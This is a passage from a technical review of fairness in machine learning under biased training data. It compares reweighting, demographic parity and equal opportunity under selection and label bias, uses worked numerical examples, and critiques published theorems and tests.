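As the sample grows, γ approaches zero and full correction becomes optimal. Since nobody knows C₁ and C₂ in advance, Asiaee and Aryan suggest trying several values of γ and keeping the one that does best on held-out data weighted to match the population.

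They use this result to question reports that fairness constraints improve accuracy. Such reports usually compare a constrained model with an ordinary unconstrained one. If the sample has too few members of Group B, the ordinary model is a poor baseline, and a parity constraint may beat it simply because it makes the model pay more attention to Group B. Suppose the constraint has the same effect as a weight λ_f and costs an amount D in accuracy. By their bounds, it can appear to help when

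C₁(λ_f − r)² + D < C₁(rₛ − r)².

The inequality compares upper bounds on the loss, so it identifies when the illusion is possible rather than when it occurs. They advise correcting the proportions first and measuring the constraint's effect against that baseline.

The invented population shows the same mistake with a different fault in the sample. With four fifths of Group B's positives missing, parity raises accuracy from 65% to 75.7%, but that is still 4.3 points below the model weighted by 1/β. Parity on the weighted sample would not lower accuracy, so the shortfall doesn't come from parity itself.

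The theory is stronger than the evidence from their experiments. On synthetic data where Group B was 10% of the sample and 50% of the population, the best weight was about 0.30, between those two shares as predicted. The average loss was 0.542 with that weight, 0.551 without correction and 0.556 with full correction, but these differences are smaller than the standard deviation across 20 runs, which was about 0.04. On Adult with the same proportions, accuracy was 82.8% without correction and 83.1% with the intermediate weight. On COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, the intermediate weight raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%. Adding a parity constraint after the correction on Adult lowered accuracy to 78.5%, a drop of 4.6 points if we treat the recorded labels as true.

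The illusion appeared in a harsher test on Adult, with 1,000 training examples, of which 5% were women. The parity model reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for the uncorrected model and 77.5% for the corrected one. Parity therefore appeared to raise accuracy by 1.4 points, but it was 1.3 points less accurate than correcting the sample. However, in another experiment with 1,000 examples and only 1% women, the uncorrected model reached 82.3%. It is hard to see why a worse sample should raise accuracy by more than seven points, and the demonstration depends on the low 74.8% baseline. When women were 10% of the sample, parity lowered accuracy even without the correction.

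### Unknown keep rates

The main objection to reweighting is that the developer needs to know how the sample was biased. Blum and Stangl warn that the form of the correction "is tied to the exact bias model". Inferring β from Group A also assumes equal base rates between groups.

The weights don't always have to be accurate, though. With half of Group B's positives missing, the sample odds are 2 for H and 1/8 for L, so any weight between 1/2 and 8 on Group B's positives produces the fair outcome. Even when the true probabilities are spread evenly, a weight of 1.5 instead of 2 lowers overall accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A developer who knows roughly how severe the selection was can therefore get most of the benefit.

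Weights cannot represent people who had no chance of entering the sample, and Du and Wu assume that there are no such people. Weights also don't add information. In the smallest datasets that Akpinar and colleagues simulated, deleting 90% of Group B's positives left about three of them, and counting each one ten times would not make them any more typical of the group.

A developer who knows which characteristics drove the selection, but not the keep rates, may still be able to put an upper limit on the parity gap in the population. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (Zhu and Sabri, 2022) derives such limits. Suppose selection depended only on group and district, and a model accepts 60% of Group A's sampled applicants in rich districts and 40% in poor ones, compared with 55% and 35% for Group B. Whatever the keep rates were, the population gap in Group A's favour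 can't exceed 60 − 35 = 25 points. If a census shows that 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B live in rich districts, the population acceptance rates are 56% and 39%, and the gap is exactly 17 points. Zhu and Sabri penalise the upper limit when training models, because a small limit guarantees a small gap in the population.

### Selection and mislabelling together

Matching Group B's share of positives to Group A's can fail when the data has both sampling bias and labeling bias. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, the best classifier makes no errors and accepts a quarter of each group (p = 1/4, η = 0). The sample keeps all of Group B's positives but only a third of its negatives, and half of those positives are then mislabeled as negative. Group B's share of labeled positives is still a quarter, so matching it to Group A's does not correct the wrong labels.

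Out of 1,200 people in Group B, 300 are positive and 900 negative. The sample keeps all 300 positives, 150 of them mislabelled as negatives, and 300 of the true negatives. It therefore shows 150 positives and 450 negatives. This base rate of 25% matches the true rate, so the weights are all 1. But the people the best classifier would accept have 150 positive labels and 150 negative ones, so an unconstrained model fits the data equally well whether it accepts them or rejects all of Group B. With slightly more mislabelling and slightly fewer positives kept, rejecting them would fit the data better.

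Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier here, but demographic parity on the sample rules it out, because that classifier accepts half of the sampled people in Group B and a quarter of those in Group A. Giving Group B's recorded positives a weight slightly above 1 would also have worked, but nothing in the base rates would lead the developer to choose that weight.

### Reweighting accurate data

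Kamiran and Calders's weights correct any difference in base rates as if it were an error. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, examined what the weights do when the difference is real. They simulated patients with and without a medical condition and made all labels accurate. A positive prediction identified a patient as having the condition. The prevalence was 10% in one group and 7%, 10% or 13.5% in the other, which made up a fifth or half of the people. This gave six settings, each with 10,000 people per run. They trained six kinds of classifier with and without the weights, and repeated the process 3,000 times.

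The weights roughly halved the parity gap where prevalence differed, and usually brought the groups' rates of missed cases closer together. Part of the improvement came from missing more cases in the group with higher prevalence. When that group was the minority, with a prevalence of 13.5%, logistic regression missed 36.8% of its cases instead of 30.7%, or about 82 more per 10,000 members. This increase accounted for roughly three quarters of the reduction in the gap between the groups' miss rates. Across the six classifiers, the miss rate for such a minority rose by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points, yet overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. With a decision tree, the groups' miss rates were almost equal beforehand, and the weights created a gap of 4.3 points.

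The size of the harm follows from the same factor that Favier and colleagues derived. The weights move each group's odds towards those of the whole sample, which lie close to the larger group's odds, so the smaller group's odds move further. When the group with more cases was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2.0 points. The same mechanism lowered the miss rate of a minority with fewer cases by 11.2 points.

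People near the threshold bear this harm. In the variant of the invented population where only 300 members of Group B have H, no one is near the threshold. Kamiran and Calders's weights then leave every decision correct, while a parity constraint lowers accuracy by six points.

The simulations used accurate labels and unselected samples, so the findings are evidence against using these weights by default, but not against correcting a known bias. Ionescu and colleagues make this distinction for postpartum depression. If a minority has a higher rate of depression and doctors record it accurately, reweighting will cause more cases to be missed. If doctors screen the minority less often, its recorded prevalence will be too low, and the same weights may correct part of the error.

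## When parity on the sample is an adequate target

Reweighting requires some knowledge of how the sample is biased, which a developer often lacks. A developer can impose a parity constraint on the sample as it stands without knowing the keep rates, but this is guaranteed to produce the fair outcome only if two conditions hold. Acceptance rates on the sample must match those in the population, and the fair classifier must make the fewest errors on the training data of all classifiers with equal acceptance rates across groups.

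### When the sample gives the right acceptance rates

Take one group and one classifier. Let k₁ be the share of the people it accepts who enter the sample, and k₀ the share of the people it rejects who do. Counting the people who remain gives

Pₛ(Ŷ = 1 | g) / Pₛ(Ŷ = 0 | g) = (k₁/k₀) · P(Ŷ = 1 | g) / P(Ŷ = 0 | g).

The sample therefore gives the right acceptance rate if and only if accepted and rejected people are equally likely to enter it. Removing half of Group B's positives from the invented population leaves 60% of the group's members with H and 90% of those with L. The fair classifier accepts H and rejects L, so the group's odds of acceptance in the sample fall from 1 to 2/3, and its acceptance rate falls from 50% to 40%.

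For the rates to be right whatever classifier the developer considers, selection must be independent of the features within each group:

P(kept | x, g) = P(kept | g) for every x.

If this condition fails, some people in the group have features that make them more likely than average to enter the sample. A classifier that accepts exactly those people has a higher acceptance rate on the sample than in the population, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The condition still allows the two groups to have different keep rates, because a developer computes each group's acceptance rate separately.

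Selection by label breaks the condition. If β is the keep rate of a group's positives and β₀ that of its negatives, then

P(kept | x, g) = β₀ + (β − β₀) P(Y = 1 | x, g).

This is the same for everyone only if the two keep rates are equal or the features say nothing about the label.

Small violations do little harm. If each member of a group is at most 10% more likely to enter the sample than any other member, k₁/k₀ lies between 1/1.1 and 1.1. If the true acceptance rate is 50%, the sample rate is then between 47.6% and 52.4%.

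The gap between the groups' acceptance rates on the sample can also be correct when both rates are wrong, because the errors may cancel. Suppose the groups have the same selection ratio and the same distribution of true probabilities. A classifier that accepts the top 40% of each group then accepts people with the same range of true probabilities in both, so selection distorts both rates by the same amount. Among classifiers that accept the highest-scoring members of each group, those with equal rates on the sample are exactly those with equal rates in the population.

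A parity constraint corrects nothing in this special case, though, because the two groups look alike in the sample. If both groups have lost four fifths of their positives, people with H have odds of 0.8 in both, and an unconstrained model rejects everyone. Its parity gap is zero in both the sample and the population, but it classifies only about half of the people correctly.

### Whether parity leads to the fair classifier

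Even a perfectly measured constraint can rule out the fair classifier. This happens, for example, when only 300 members of Group B have H. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove that when base rates differ, any method that removes all information about the group from the data's features will have at least a certain total error across the groups.

A classifier that accepts 45% of a group whose base rate is 38% must be wrong about at least 7% of that group. If it accepts the same share of both groups, the two error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between the base rates. In the variant with 300 H-members, the base rates are 50% and 38%, so the error rates must add up to at least 12%. This lower bound is weak here because the fair classifier already errs on 20% of each group. It matters most when the features can predict the label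 almost perfectly.

Errors in a sample can also hide a real gap in acceptance rates. Suppose that 600 members of Group B have H and 400 have L, and the sample has lost half of the group's positives, leaving 360 people with H and 360 with L. The fair classifier accepts half of each group on the sample, so a parity constraint does not change it, although it accepts 60% of Group B in the population. The bank reaches the fair outcome by accident, but its report of a zero parity gap would be false for the population, and the same constraint would be harmful on a more representative sample.

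Even if the fair classifier satisfies parity, training will select it only if it makes fewer errors on the training data than the other classifiers that satisfy parity. It will do so if the labels are accurate given the features and the developer can fit any classifier, because the fair classifier is then the best choice for every kind of person. But an unconstrained model would then find it too. Parity on the sample is therefore useful mainly under label bias, when the labels are wrong but the acceptance rates are right.

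### A theorem that seems to contradict the counterexample

Blum and Stangl hold that parity cannot recover the fair classifier from a sample that has lost some of Group B's positives. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* uses the same model of the bias, and its Theorem 7 gives conditions under which parity does recover it. As before, r is Group B's share of the population, η the error rate of the best classifier and u the probability that a positive who stays in the sample has a negative label. The theorem states that parity works if and only if

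β(1 − η)(1 − 2η − 2r(u − η)) + β₀η(1 − 2η − 2r(1 − η)) > 0

and

βη(1 − 2r(1 − u) − 2η(1 − r)) + β₀(1 − η)(1 − 2η(1 − r)) > 0.

In the invented population with half of Group B's positives missing, r is 1/2, η is 0.2, u is 0, β is 1/2 and β₀ is 1. The left sides are 0.28 and 0.62, both positive, so by the theorem parity should give the fair outcome. But parity on that sample makes the bank accept one in six people with L. The theorem also fails on Blum and Stangl's own counterexample, where η is 0. The left sides are then 0.5 and 1, but the best classifier accepts a third of Group B's sample and half of Group A's.

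The proof suggests an explanation. The paper marks the features with a tilde when the bias has changed their distribution, as selection by label does. But in Proposition 18, which derives the group thresholds for parity, the proof averages over the features without a tilde and uses the groups' sizes before selection. Correcting this would change only the group sizes in the threshold formula. It would invalidate a later step in the proof of Theorem 7, which treats a classifier's acceptance rates on the biased data as equal to its rates on the original data. The paper makes the same assumption earlier, when it remarks that a result about equal opportunity on biased data extends easily to parity.

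Theorem 7 therefore seems to concern parity measured on the population. The developer learns the probability of a favourable label from the biased sample, but counts people as they occur in the population. If so, the theorem is correct and doesn't conflict with Blum and Stangl, whose learner checks the constraint on the biased data.

The conditions also become much simpler. Let s_H be the share of positive labels among Group B's sampled people whom the best classifier would accept, and s_L the share among those it would reject. Dividing each condition by a positive factor turns the pair into

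(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r(2s_H − 1) > 0 and (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r(1 − 2s_L) > 0.

The left condition holds when accepting people with H in both groups produces fewer apparent errors than rejecting them in both. The right condition is the corresponding comparison for people with L. When half of Group B's positives are missing, s_H is 2/3 and s_L is 1/9, which gives 0.47 and 0.69. Multiplying these by 0.6 and 0.9 respectively gives the theorem's 0.28 and 0.62. When four fifths are missing, the values are 0.24 and 0.75, so parity measured on the population still gives the fair outcome. It fails only when fewer than one in sixteen of Group B's positives remain.

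Under label bias alone, everyone stays in the sample and the two ways of measuring parity coincide, so Theorem 7 holds as it stands. With β = β₀ = 1, the right condition is always true and the left one reduces to

u < (1 − 2η) / (2r(1 − η)).

In the worked example, where the groups are of equal size and η = 0.2, parity works until three quarters of Group B's positives are mislabelled. If Group B is at most 37.5% of the population, parity works however many of these positives are mislabelled. But if Group B is 90% of the population, parity fails once about 42% of them are mislabelled.

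### Measuring parity on unlabelled data

A developer therefore does not have to measure parity on the training sample. Acceptance rates depend on features and groups but not on labels, so unlabelled records from the population are enough. A bank knows who defaulted only among the applicants it approved, but it may have kept the application forms of everyone it refused. It can train a model on the approved applicants, run it on all applicants, and set each group's threshold so that acceptance rates among all applicants are equal across groups. Wick and colleagues similarly used unlabelled data for the parity term when training one of their models.

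The developer can count errors on the sample while measuring acceptance rates on the population. Group B then carries less weight in the error count because some of its people are missing from the sample. This differs slightly from the setting of Theorem 7, which also counts errors as if the sample had the population's mix of features. If selection depends only on group and label and the recorded labels are correct, the conditions for recovery are the same as Blum and Stangl's for equal opportunity. In the invented population, these conditions hold no matter how few of Group B's positives remain, as long as there is enough data to train on.

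The table gives overall accuracy in the population for five versions of the example. In the last column, the developer counts errors on the sample and measures acceptance rates on the population.

| Data on Group B | No constraint | Equal opportunity on the sample | Parity on the sample | Parity on the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the positives missing | 80% | 80% | 77.5% | 80% |
| Four fifths of the positives missing | 65% | 80% | 75.7% | 80% |
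| Half of the positives missing, all with H | 80% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 80% |
| Records mainly from poor districts | 80% | 78.6% | 77.5% | 80% |
| Accurate data, but only 300 people with H | 80% | 76.8% | 74% | 74% |

Demographic parity on the population does better than equal opportunity when selection into the training sample depends on features. Equal opportunity relies on the sampled positives to represent all of Group B's positives. Parity on the population uses unlabelled data that include the people missing from the training sample, whatever kept them out.

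The advantage is smaller when there are borderline applicants. In the variant with evenly spread true probabilities and half of Group B's positives missing, parity on the population gives the same model as equal opportunity, with a threshold of 0.57 in both groups. That model is barely more accurate than the one from parity on the sample, but unlike that one, it doesn't favour Group B. The threshold is still too high because the constraint equalises the rates without removing the bias from the scores.

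This method requires unlabelled data that represent the people on whom the bank will use the model and that record, or at least indicate, their group. The bank's past applicants may not resemble future ones, particularly if members of Group B stopped applying because the bank used to refuse them.

### Too few people from one group

When selection into the sample depends only on group, the acceptance rates remain correct. Such selection can still cause problems if base rates differ, if both groups must share a rule, or if data are scarce.

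Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) study groups with different base rates in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*. They assume that features and group together determine the label, so a perfect classifier is possible. They find that when one group makes up more than half of the training data, the most accurate classifier under exact parity accepts every group at the majority group's base rate.

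For two groups, the reason is simple arithmetic. If the classifier accepts a share a of everyone, it must err on at least |a − b_A| of Group A and |a − b_B| of Group B, where b_A and b_B are the base rates. Its total error is at least

(1 − r)|a − b_A| + r|a − b_B|,

where r is now Group B's share of the sample. Moving a towards the larger group's base rate always lowers this sum, so the minimum lies at that base rate.

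Sampling groups at different rates can change which decisions a parity constraint produces, even though it doesn't change the parity gap of any given set of decisions. Suppose the base rates are 50% in Group A and 30% in Group B, and Group B is 60% of the population but only 20% of the sample. On the sample, the most accurate way to satisfy parity is to accept 50% of each group, which adds errors for 20% of Group B. In the population, that lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, while accepting 30% of each group would lower it by only 8. Weighting the groups by their true sizes would have led the developer to choose the 30% rate.

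Most developers allow a small gap instead of none. Lei and colleagues cover this case too. If the majority's share of the data is 1/2 + m, they show that each group's distribution of predictions lies within

(1/2 + 1/(4m)) ε

of the majority's distribution of labels. Here ε is the largest permitted sum of the differences between each group's rate and the overall rate, added over both possible decisions. With two groups, ε is twice the parity gap. So if Group A is 80% of the data and the permitted gap is three points, each group's acceptance rate is within eight points of Group A's base rate. At 55% the same formula allows 33 points, which is almost no restriction. For penalties based on other measures of dependence, such as mutual information, they bound only the average distance across groups, so a small group can deviate further.

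Their extension to features that predict the label imperfectly is less relevant to a bank. They assume that the features shift the label probabilities by the same factor in every group. They also judge a model by how closely its random decisions reproduce those probabilities, so the ideal model would accept an applicant 80% of the time if that person had an 80% chance of repaying. A bank that wants to be right as often as possible would always accept that applicant.

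The pull towards the majority's acceptance rate can help. When the true base rates are equal but the labels for Group B, the minority, are too negative, parity raises Group B's acceptance rate towards Group A's, as intended. If Group B is the majority, parity instead lowers Group A's rate towards Group B's, which is why it fails with much less mislabelling when Group B is 90% of the population.

Lei and colleagues propose training against the worst case over a range of group proportions close to the sample's. The algorithm alternates between improving the classifier and shifting weight towards the groups that currently raise its penalised loss the most. A developer with census figures can set the weights directly, but one without them can use this method with only a guess at how far the sample's proportions might be wrong. They report that it reduced the lean towards the majority in experiments.

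Such a lean can also arise without a parity constraint. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary training can settle on a model that has learned mostly the majority's patterns and neglects features that matter for the minority. It also derives a lower bound on the additional training needed to get past this stage. If training stops too early, the model could therefore treat Group B badly even if the sample's labels and acceptance rates were right.

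### Equal error rates when group sizes change

Maity and colleagues examine samples with the wrong group proportions, but they study risk parity rather than demographic parity. Risk parity requires the same average loss in every group, which for yes/no decisions can mean the same error rate. A model may have equal error rates and very different acceptance rates, or the reverse.

They assume that a model's error rate within each group is the same in the sample as in the population, and only the groups' sizes differ. Suppose an unconstrained model errs on 10% of Group A and 30% of Group B, while the best model with equal error rates errs on 20% of each. Their Theorem 3.2 gives the share of Group A in the population above which the constraint lowers accuracy:

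(30 − 20) / (30 − 10) = 1/2.

If Group A is 70% of the population, the unconstrained model errs on 16% of people, and the constraint raises that error rate. If Group A is 40%, the unconstrained model errs on 22%, and the constraint lowers it. Enforcing equal risk on a mildly unbalanced sample can therefore do harm, because the constraint can introduce more errors than it corrects.

A stronger result holds when the population's best model already has equal error rates across groups. Enforcing equal error rates then recovers that model, however wrong the sample's group proportions are. A model with a 20% error rate in both groups has a 20% error rate in any mixture of them, so changing the mixture cannot change how the models allowed by the constraint rank.

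Demographic parity has no such property. Suppose a developer can choose between two rules that both satisfy parity by accepting half of each group. The first errs on 10% of Group A and 30% of Group B, and the second on 20% of Group A and 10% of Group B. On a sample that is 90% Group A, the overall error rate is 12% for the first rule and 19% for the second, so the developer picks the first. If the groups are equally large in the population, the rates there are 20% and 15%, so the second rule would have been better, but the parity constraint does not exclude the first.

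Maity and colleagues extend the theory to errors within each group and label, which is closer to equalized odds. Selecting by label doesn't change those errors if every positive in a group is equally likely to stay in the sample. Their simplest sufficient condition for recovery is that the sample has the right overall share of positives, even if the mix of groups among those positives is wrong. The invented population doesn't meet this condition when half of Group B's positives are missing, because the overall share falls from 50% to 43%. This doesn't contradict Blum and Stangl's result that equalized odds recovers the fair classifier in that case, because the condition isn't necessary for recovery.

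They tested this extension by training logistic regressions with a tight or a loose limit on violations of equalized odds. In a simulation, they shrank one of two equal-sized groups to as little as 2% of the training data. Over 100 runs, the tightly constrained model had nearly constant accuracy on balanced test data, while the loosely constrained model fell to about 75% when the group was smallest. On COMPAS, with four groups defined by gender and race, the tight constraint raised accuracy from 63.4% to 65.2% on a test set built with equal-sized groups, but lowered it from 66.8% to 66.0% on test data with the original proportions. Both experiments used equalized odds and took the recorded labels as true. They support using a fairness constraint to correct for wrong group proportions, but provide little evidence about demographic parity.

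### Selection in causal graphs

Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs to describe selection, with arrows into a "selection node" showing what determines who enters the sample. They ask which properties of the best model for the sample carry over to the population. The properties they consider include calibration, meaning that among people in a group with a score of 0.7, 70% are positive, and sufficiency, meaning that people with the same score are equally likely to be positive whatever their group.

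For a model that uses both features and group, they find that calibration and sufficiency carry over when selection depends on features, group or both. If selection depends on the label alone, the scores are wrong in the same way in both groups, so only sufficiency carries over. If it depends on the label together with group or features, neither is guaranteed to carry over. To check part of this, they trained models on 50,000 simulated people drawn under selection and tested them on 20,000 drawn without it. When selection depended on the label alone, the sample kept 80% of positives and 40% of negatives in both groups. The calibration curves agreed with the theory.

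Similar reasoning applies to demographic parity, which their results under selection don't cover. Parity on the sample implies parity in the population if, within each group, entry into the sample is independent of the score. An arrow from group to the selection node doesn't violate this condition, but an arrow from the features or the label generally does.

Selection by label alone comes close to the special case in which the errors cancel, because the selection ratio, and therefore the corrected threshold δ/(1 + δ), is the same in both groups. But parity on the sample would still be unreliable if the groups had different distributions of true probabilities, as they did in the simulation by Pfohl and colleagues.

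The table lists the main cases and includes label bias for comparison. Any repair that relies on parity assumes that the fair classifier satisfies parity in the population.

| What went wrong | Is the parity gap on the sample right? | What repairs the model or the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Labels wrong, depending on group and true label | Yes | Parity on the sample, unless the mislabelling is too severe |
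| Selection by group only | Yes | Weighting the groups by their population sizes, if they share a rule or differ in base rate |
| Selection by group and features | Generally no | Weights based on features and group, or measuring parity on unlabelled population data |
| Selection by group and label | No, if the features predict the label | Weights based on group and label, equal opportunity, or parity on population data, the last two only under their recovery conditions |
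| Selection by label only | Only if the groups have the same distribution of true probabilities and the model accepts the highest scores in each | Weights based on the label, or a common threshold of δ/(1 + δ) |
| Selection by features and label together | Generally no | Weights for each combination of features, group and label; population data repair the measured gap but not the scores |

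## Whether the kind of bias can be known from the data

Enforcing parity on the sample can undo mislabelling, but it generally doesn't produce the fair outcome when the sample was selected by group and label. To choose the right remedy, a developer therefore needs to know which kind of bias is present, but often has only the biased data. Favier and colleagues work out how much a developer can learn about the kind of bias from those data.

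### A test for label bias

Suppose both groups have the same base rate b in the fair distribution, and their labels then flip at rates that depend only on the group and the true label. As before, u is the probability that a positive becomes a negative, v is the probability that a negative becomes a positive, and u + v < 1. Among people with any given features, the recorded share of positives is a weighted average of 1 − u and v, so it lies between v and 1 − u.

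For a whole group, the recorded share of positives is s = b(1 − u) + (1 − b)v. Let M₁ be the highest share of positives recorded for any kind of person in the group, and M₀ the highest share of negatives. Since 1 − u is at least M₁, s is at least bM₁. By the same reasoning, 1 − s is at least (1 − b)M₀. Rearranging gives limits on the true base rate:

1 − (1 − s)/M₀ ≤ b ≤ s/M₁.

Each group has an interval of this kind. By Theorem 6.1, the intervals must overlap if the groups started with equal base rates and label bias was the only bias introduced afterward. Favier and colleagues illustrate the test with two invented datasets, of 100 and 180 people. The entries give the number of positives among the people with each degree.

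| Dataset | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, men | 0 of 10 | 24 of 32 | 21 of 21 | 45 of 63 |
| 100 people, women | 0 of 20 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 9 | 10 of 37 |
| 180 people, men | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 50 of 90 |
| 180 people, women | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 40 of 90 |

In the 100-person dataset, every man with a doctorate is positive and every man with only a bachelor's degree is negative, so M₁ and M₀ are both 1 for men. Their true base rate must therefore equal the recorded 5/7, or 71%. For women, M₀ is also 1 but M₁ is 2/3, which puts their true base rate between 10/37 and 15/37, or 27% and 41%. The men's 71% lies outside this range, so if the two groups' true base rates are equal, mislabelling can't explain the difference in their recorded rates.

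In the 180-person dataset, M₁ and M₀ are 2/3 for both sexes. The men's interval runs from 1/3 to 5/6 and the women's from 1/6 to 2/3. They overlap between 1/3 and 2/3, so label bias is a possible explanation.

Favier and colleagues require u and v to add up to less than one, as if this involved no loss of generality, but without that requirement the 100-person dataset would pass the test. If the records showed every positive woman as negative and about 95% of negative women as positive, the women's true base rate would also be 71%. Nobody would seriously propose such errors, but the test does assume that the recorded labels are still positively correlated with the true ones.

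The test is strongest when each group has some people whose recorded label is certain to be positive and others whose recorded label is certain to be negative. Every interval then shrinks to a single point, and any difference in recorded base rates rules out label bias. Favier and colleagues suggest that when a model performs worse for one group, label bias may be the reason, because mislabelling makes predictions less certain. But uninformative features also make predictions less certain. In the invented population of H and L, nobody's probability is above 80%, even though all the labels are correct.

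The test also requires the exact share of positives for every kind of person, which Favier and colleagues acknowledge is hard to obtain. The 41% upper limit for women is based on nine women with doctorates.

The amount of mislabelling can't be determined from a dataset that passes. By Theorem 6.2, any base rate in the overlap is possible, usually with a range of values for u and v, and the right thresholds can differ between these possibilities. In the 180-person dataset the thresholds are the same, because the recorded share that corresponds to a true probability of one half, (1 − u + v)/2, always lies between 1/3 and 2/3, apart from ties at the ends of the overlap. The fair classifier therefore accepts men with a master's degree or a doctorate and women with a doctorate. That is two thirds of the men and one third of the women, so a parity constraint would not produce the fair outcome,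 even though the base rates are equal and the only fault is in the labels.

### Why no dataset can rule out selection

Selection multiplies a group's odds of a positive label by the group's selection ratio. If both groups start with the same base rate, and therefore the same odds, dividing one group's odds in the sample by the other's leaves

(odds in B's sample) / (odds in A's sample) = δ_B / δ_A.

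According to Theorem 6.3, a pair of selection ratios could have produced the data if and only if it satisfies this equation. (The formula printed in the theorem contains a slip that makes one group's keep rates cancel out, so the equation here comes from the proof.) Some pair always satisfies it, so every dataset is compatible with equal base rates followed by selection. The 100-person dataset, which failed the test for label bias, fits if the women's selection ratio is 4/27 of the men's.

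The equation determines only the ratio between the two selection ratios. When the sample from the invented population is missing half of Group B's positives, the odds are 1 in Group A and 1/2 in Group B, so δ_B must be half of δ_A, but δ_A could be anything.

| Selection ratios, A and B | True base rate | True chance with H | True chance with L | Fair decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1/2 | 50% | 80% | 20% | accept H, reject L |
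| 8 and 4 | 11% | 33% | 3% | reject everyone |
| 1/8 and 1/16 | 89% | 97% | 67% | accept everyone |

All three rows produce the same proportions in the sample, but the fair decisions differ greatly from row to row. Blum and Stangl can infer β from Group A because they assume Group A's data are complete, which is true only in the top row. More data of the same kind could not replace that assumption.

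The same sample also passes the test for label bias. Group A's interval runs from 3/8 to 5/8 and Group B's from 1/4 to 1/2. So Group B might have only 750 members and not be missing 250 positives. In that case, 375 members would be truly positive, including all 300 with H, and the records would show 125 of the 375 as negatives.

If Group A's data are known to be right and the base rate is one half, both explanations lead to the same decisions. Under either kind of bias, a person whose true probability equals the group's true base rate has a recorded probability equal to the group's recorded base rate. When the true base rate is one half, the right threshold for Group B is therefore its recorded base rate, here one third. At other base rates, the explanations lead to different thresholds. Suppose the true base rate is 25% and Group B's recorded rate is 10%. The right threshold for Group B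 is then 25% if positives are missing, but 20% if they are mislabeled.

Unlabelled records from the population can help distinguish selection from mislabelling, because only selection changes the mix of features. If 50% of Group B has H in the population but only 40% has it in the sample, mislabelling alone can't explain the difference. This comparison can show that there was selection, but not whether some of the labels are also wrong.

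### If people with the same features have equal chances

The rival assumption about the fair world, which Favier and colleagues call "We're All Equal", is that people with the same features have equal chances whatever their group. It allows sharper tests because a developer can compare similar people across groups.

Under label bias, each group's recorded probability is a linear function of the same true probability, so the two groups' recorded probabilities must lie on a straight line when plotted against each other (Theorem 6.6). In the 100-person dataset, the shares of positives for the three degrees are 0, 3/4 and 1 for men and 0, 1/2 and 2/3 for women. The women's share is always two thirds of the men's, as it would be if a third of the truly positive women were labelled negative. The points for the 180-person dataset do not lie on a straight line, because men with a master's degree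 have the same share of positives as men with a doctorate, while women with a master's degree have only half the share of women with a doctorate.

Under selection bias, the odds must be proportional (Theorem 6.8). Both datasets fail this test. The table shows which explanations remain possible.

| Assumption about the fair world | Kind of bias | 100-person dataset | 180-person dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
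| Equal base rates | Label | ruled out | possible |
| Equal base rates | Selection | possible | possible |
| Equal chances given the features | Label | possible | ruled out |
| Equal chances given the features | Selection | ruled out | ruled out |

A failed test therefore shows that a given assumption and a given kind of bias can't both be true of the data. The 100-person dataset is evidence against label bias only for someone who already believes the base rates are equal.

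Its two remaining explanations lead to different conclusions about whether parity is a sensible target. If the men's data are correct, both imply that the fair classifier accepts everyone with a master's degree or a doctorate, a group that includes 84% of men. This classifier accepts 46% of women in the population if a third of the positive women have the wrong label, and 79% if positive women are missing from the sample instead.

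The developer could train a model that uses the group as an input, then switch each person's group and compare the scores before and after. Favier and colleagues suggest that a high linear correlation between the scores points to label bias, and a high linear correlation between the odds points to selection bias. But the two kinds of bias can produce nearly the same data. In their example of selection bias, 33.3% of women with a master's degree and 40% of women with a doctorate are positive. If label bias had produced the other figures, the share for doctorates would be 38.9%. The example has only 50 women with doctorates, and no test could tell 38.9% from 40% with that few.

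### Bias that changes the order within a group

These tests assume that the chance of mislabelling or selection depends only on the group and the true label, so bias never changes the order of people within a group. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, argue that most fairness methods make the same assumption without stating it. For example, the methods may assume that a better fit to one group's data must also be an improvement when measured against the fair probabilities, or that separate thresholds for each group are enough to undo the bias. Favier and Calders prove that such beliefs hold only if the bias, or its correction, preserves the order within each group.

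Their main example uses the number of languages a person speaks and whether the person is religious to predict who will obtain a doctorate. All six combinations are equally common.

| Languages spoken | Fair chance, not religious | Fair chance, religious | Recorded chance, not religious | Recorded chance, religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 4% | 3% | 4% | 2% |

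The base rates are equal in the fair world, but bias in academia discourages religious people from applying. If a university wants to accept everyone with at least a 2% chance and applies that threshold to the recorded figures, it rejects religious people who speak two languages, although their fair chance is higher than that of the non-religious people with two languages whom it accepts. Lowering the threshold to 1% for religious people corrects the mistake, because the university then accepts everyone who speaks two or more languages. This is the fair decision, and it satisfies parity. At a fair threshold of 4%, however, the university would accept a third of the non-religious people and no religious people, so even in this example parity holds only for some thresholds.

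Separate thresholds work because the bias doesn't reverse the order of any two people within a group. In the fair world, religious people with two languages have the same chances as those with three. The bias makes their chances differ, but a threshold of 1% accepts both.

Favier and Calders also describe a bias that does reorder people. Suppose a model for screening job applications favours men. One man writes about himself in the first person, and another writes in the third person, using "he" throughout. The model may rank the second man higher only because his application makes it clearer that he is a man. This would be unfair to the first man as well as to women, but comparing men with women would not reveal the unfairness to him.

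No group threshold can fix this, because any threshold that admits the man with the lower score also admits the man with the higher one. Weights based only on group and label don't help either, since they multiply the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor. The developer has to find out which people the bias affects and use a better label or a correction that depends on their features. Favier and Calders raise the possibility that fairness should take into account how easily a person's group can be predicted.

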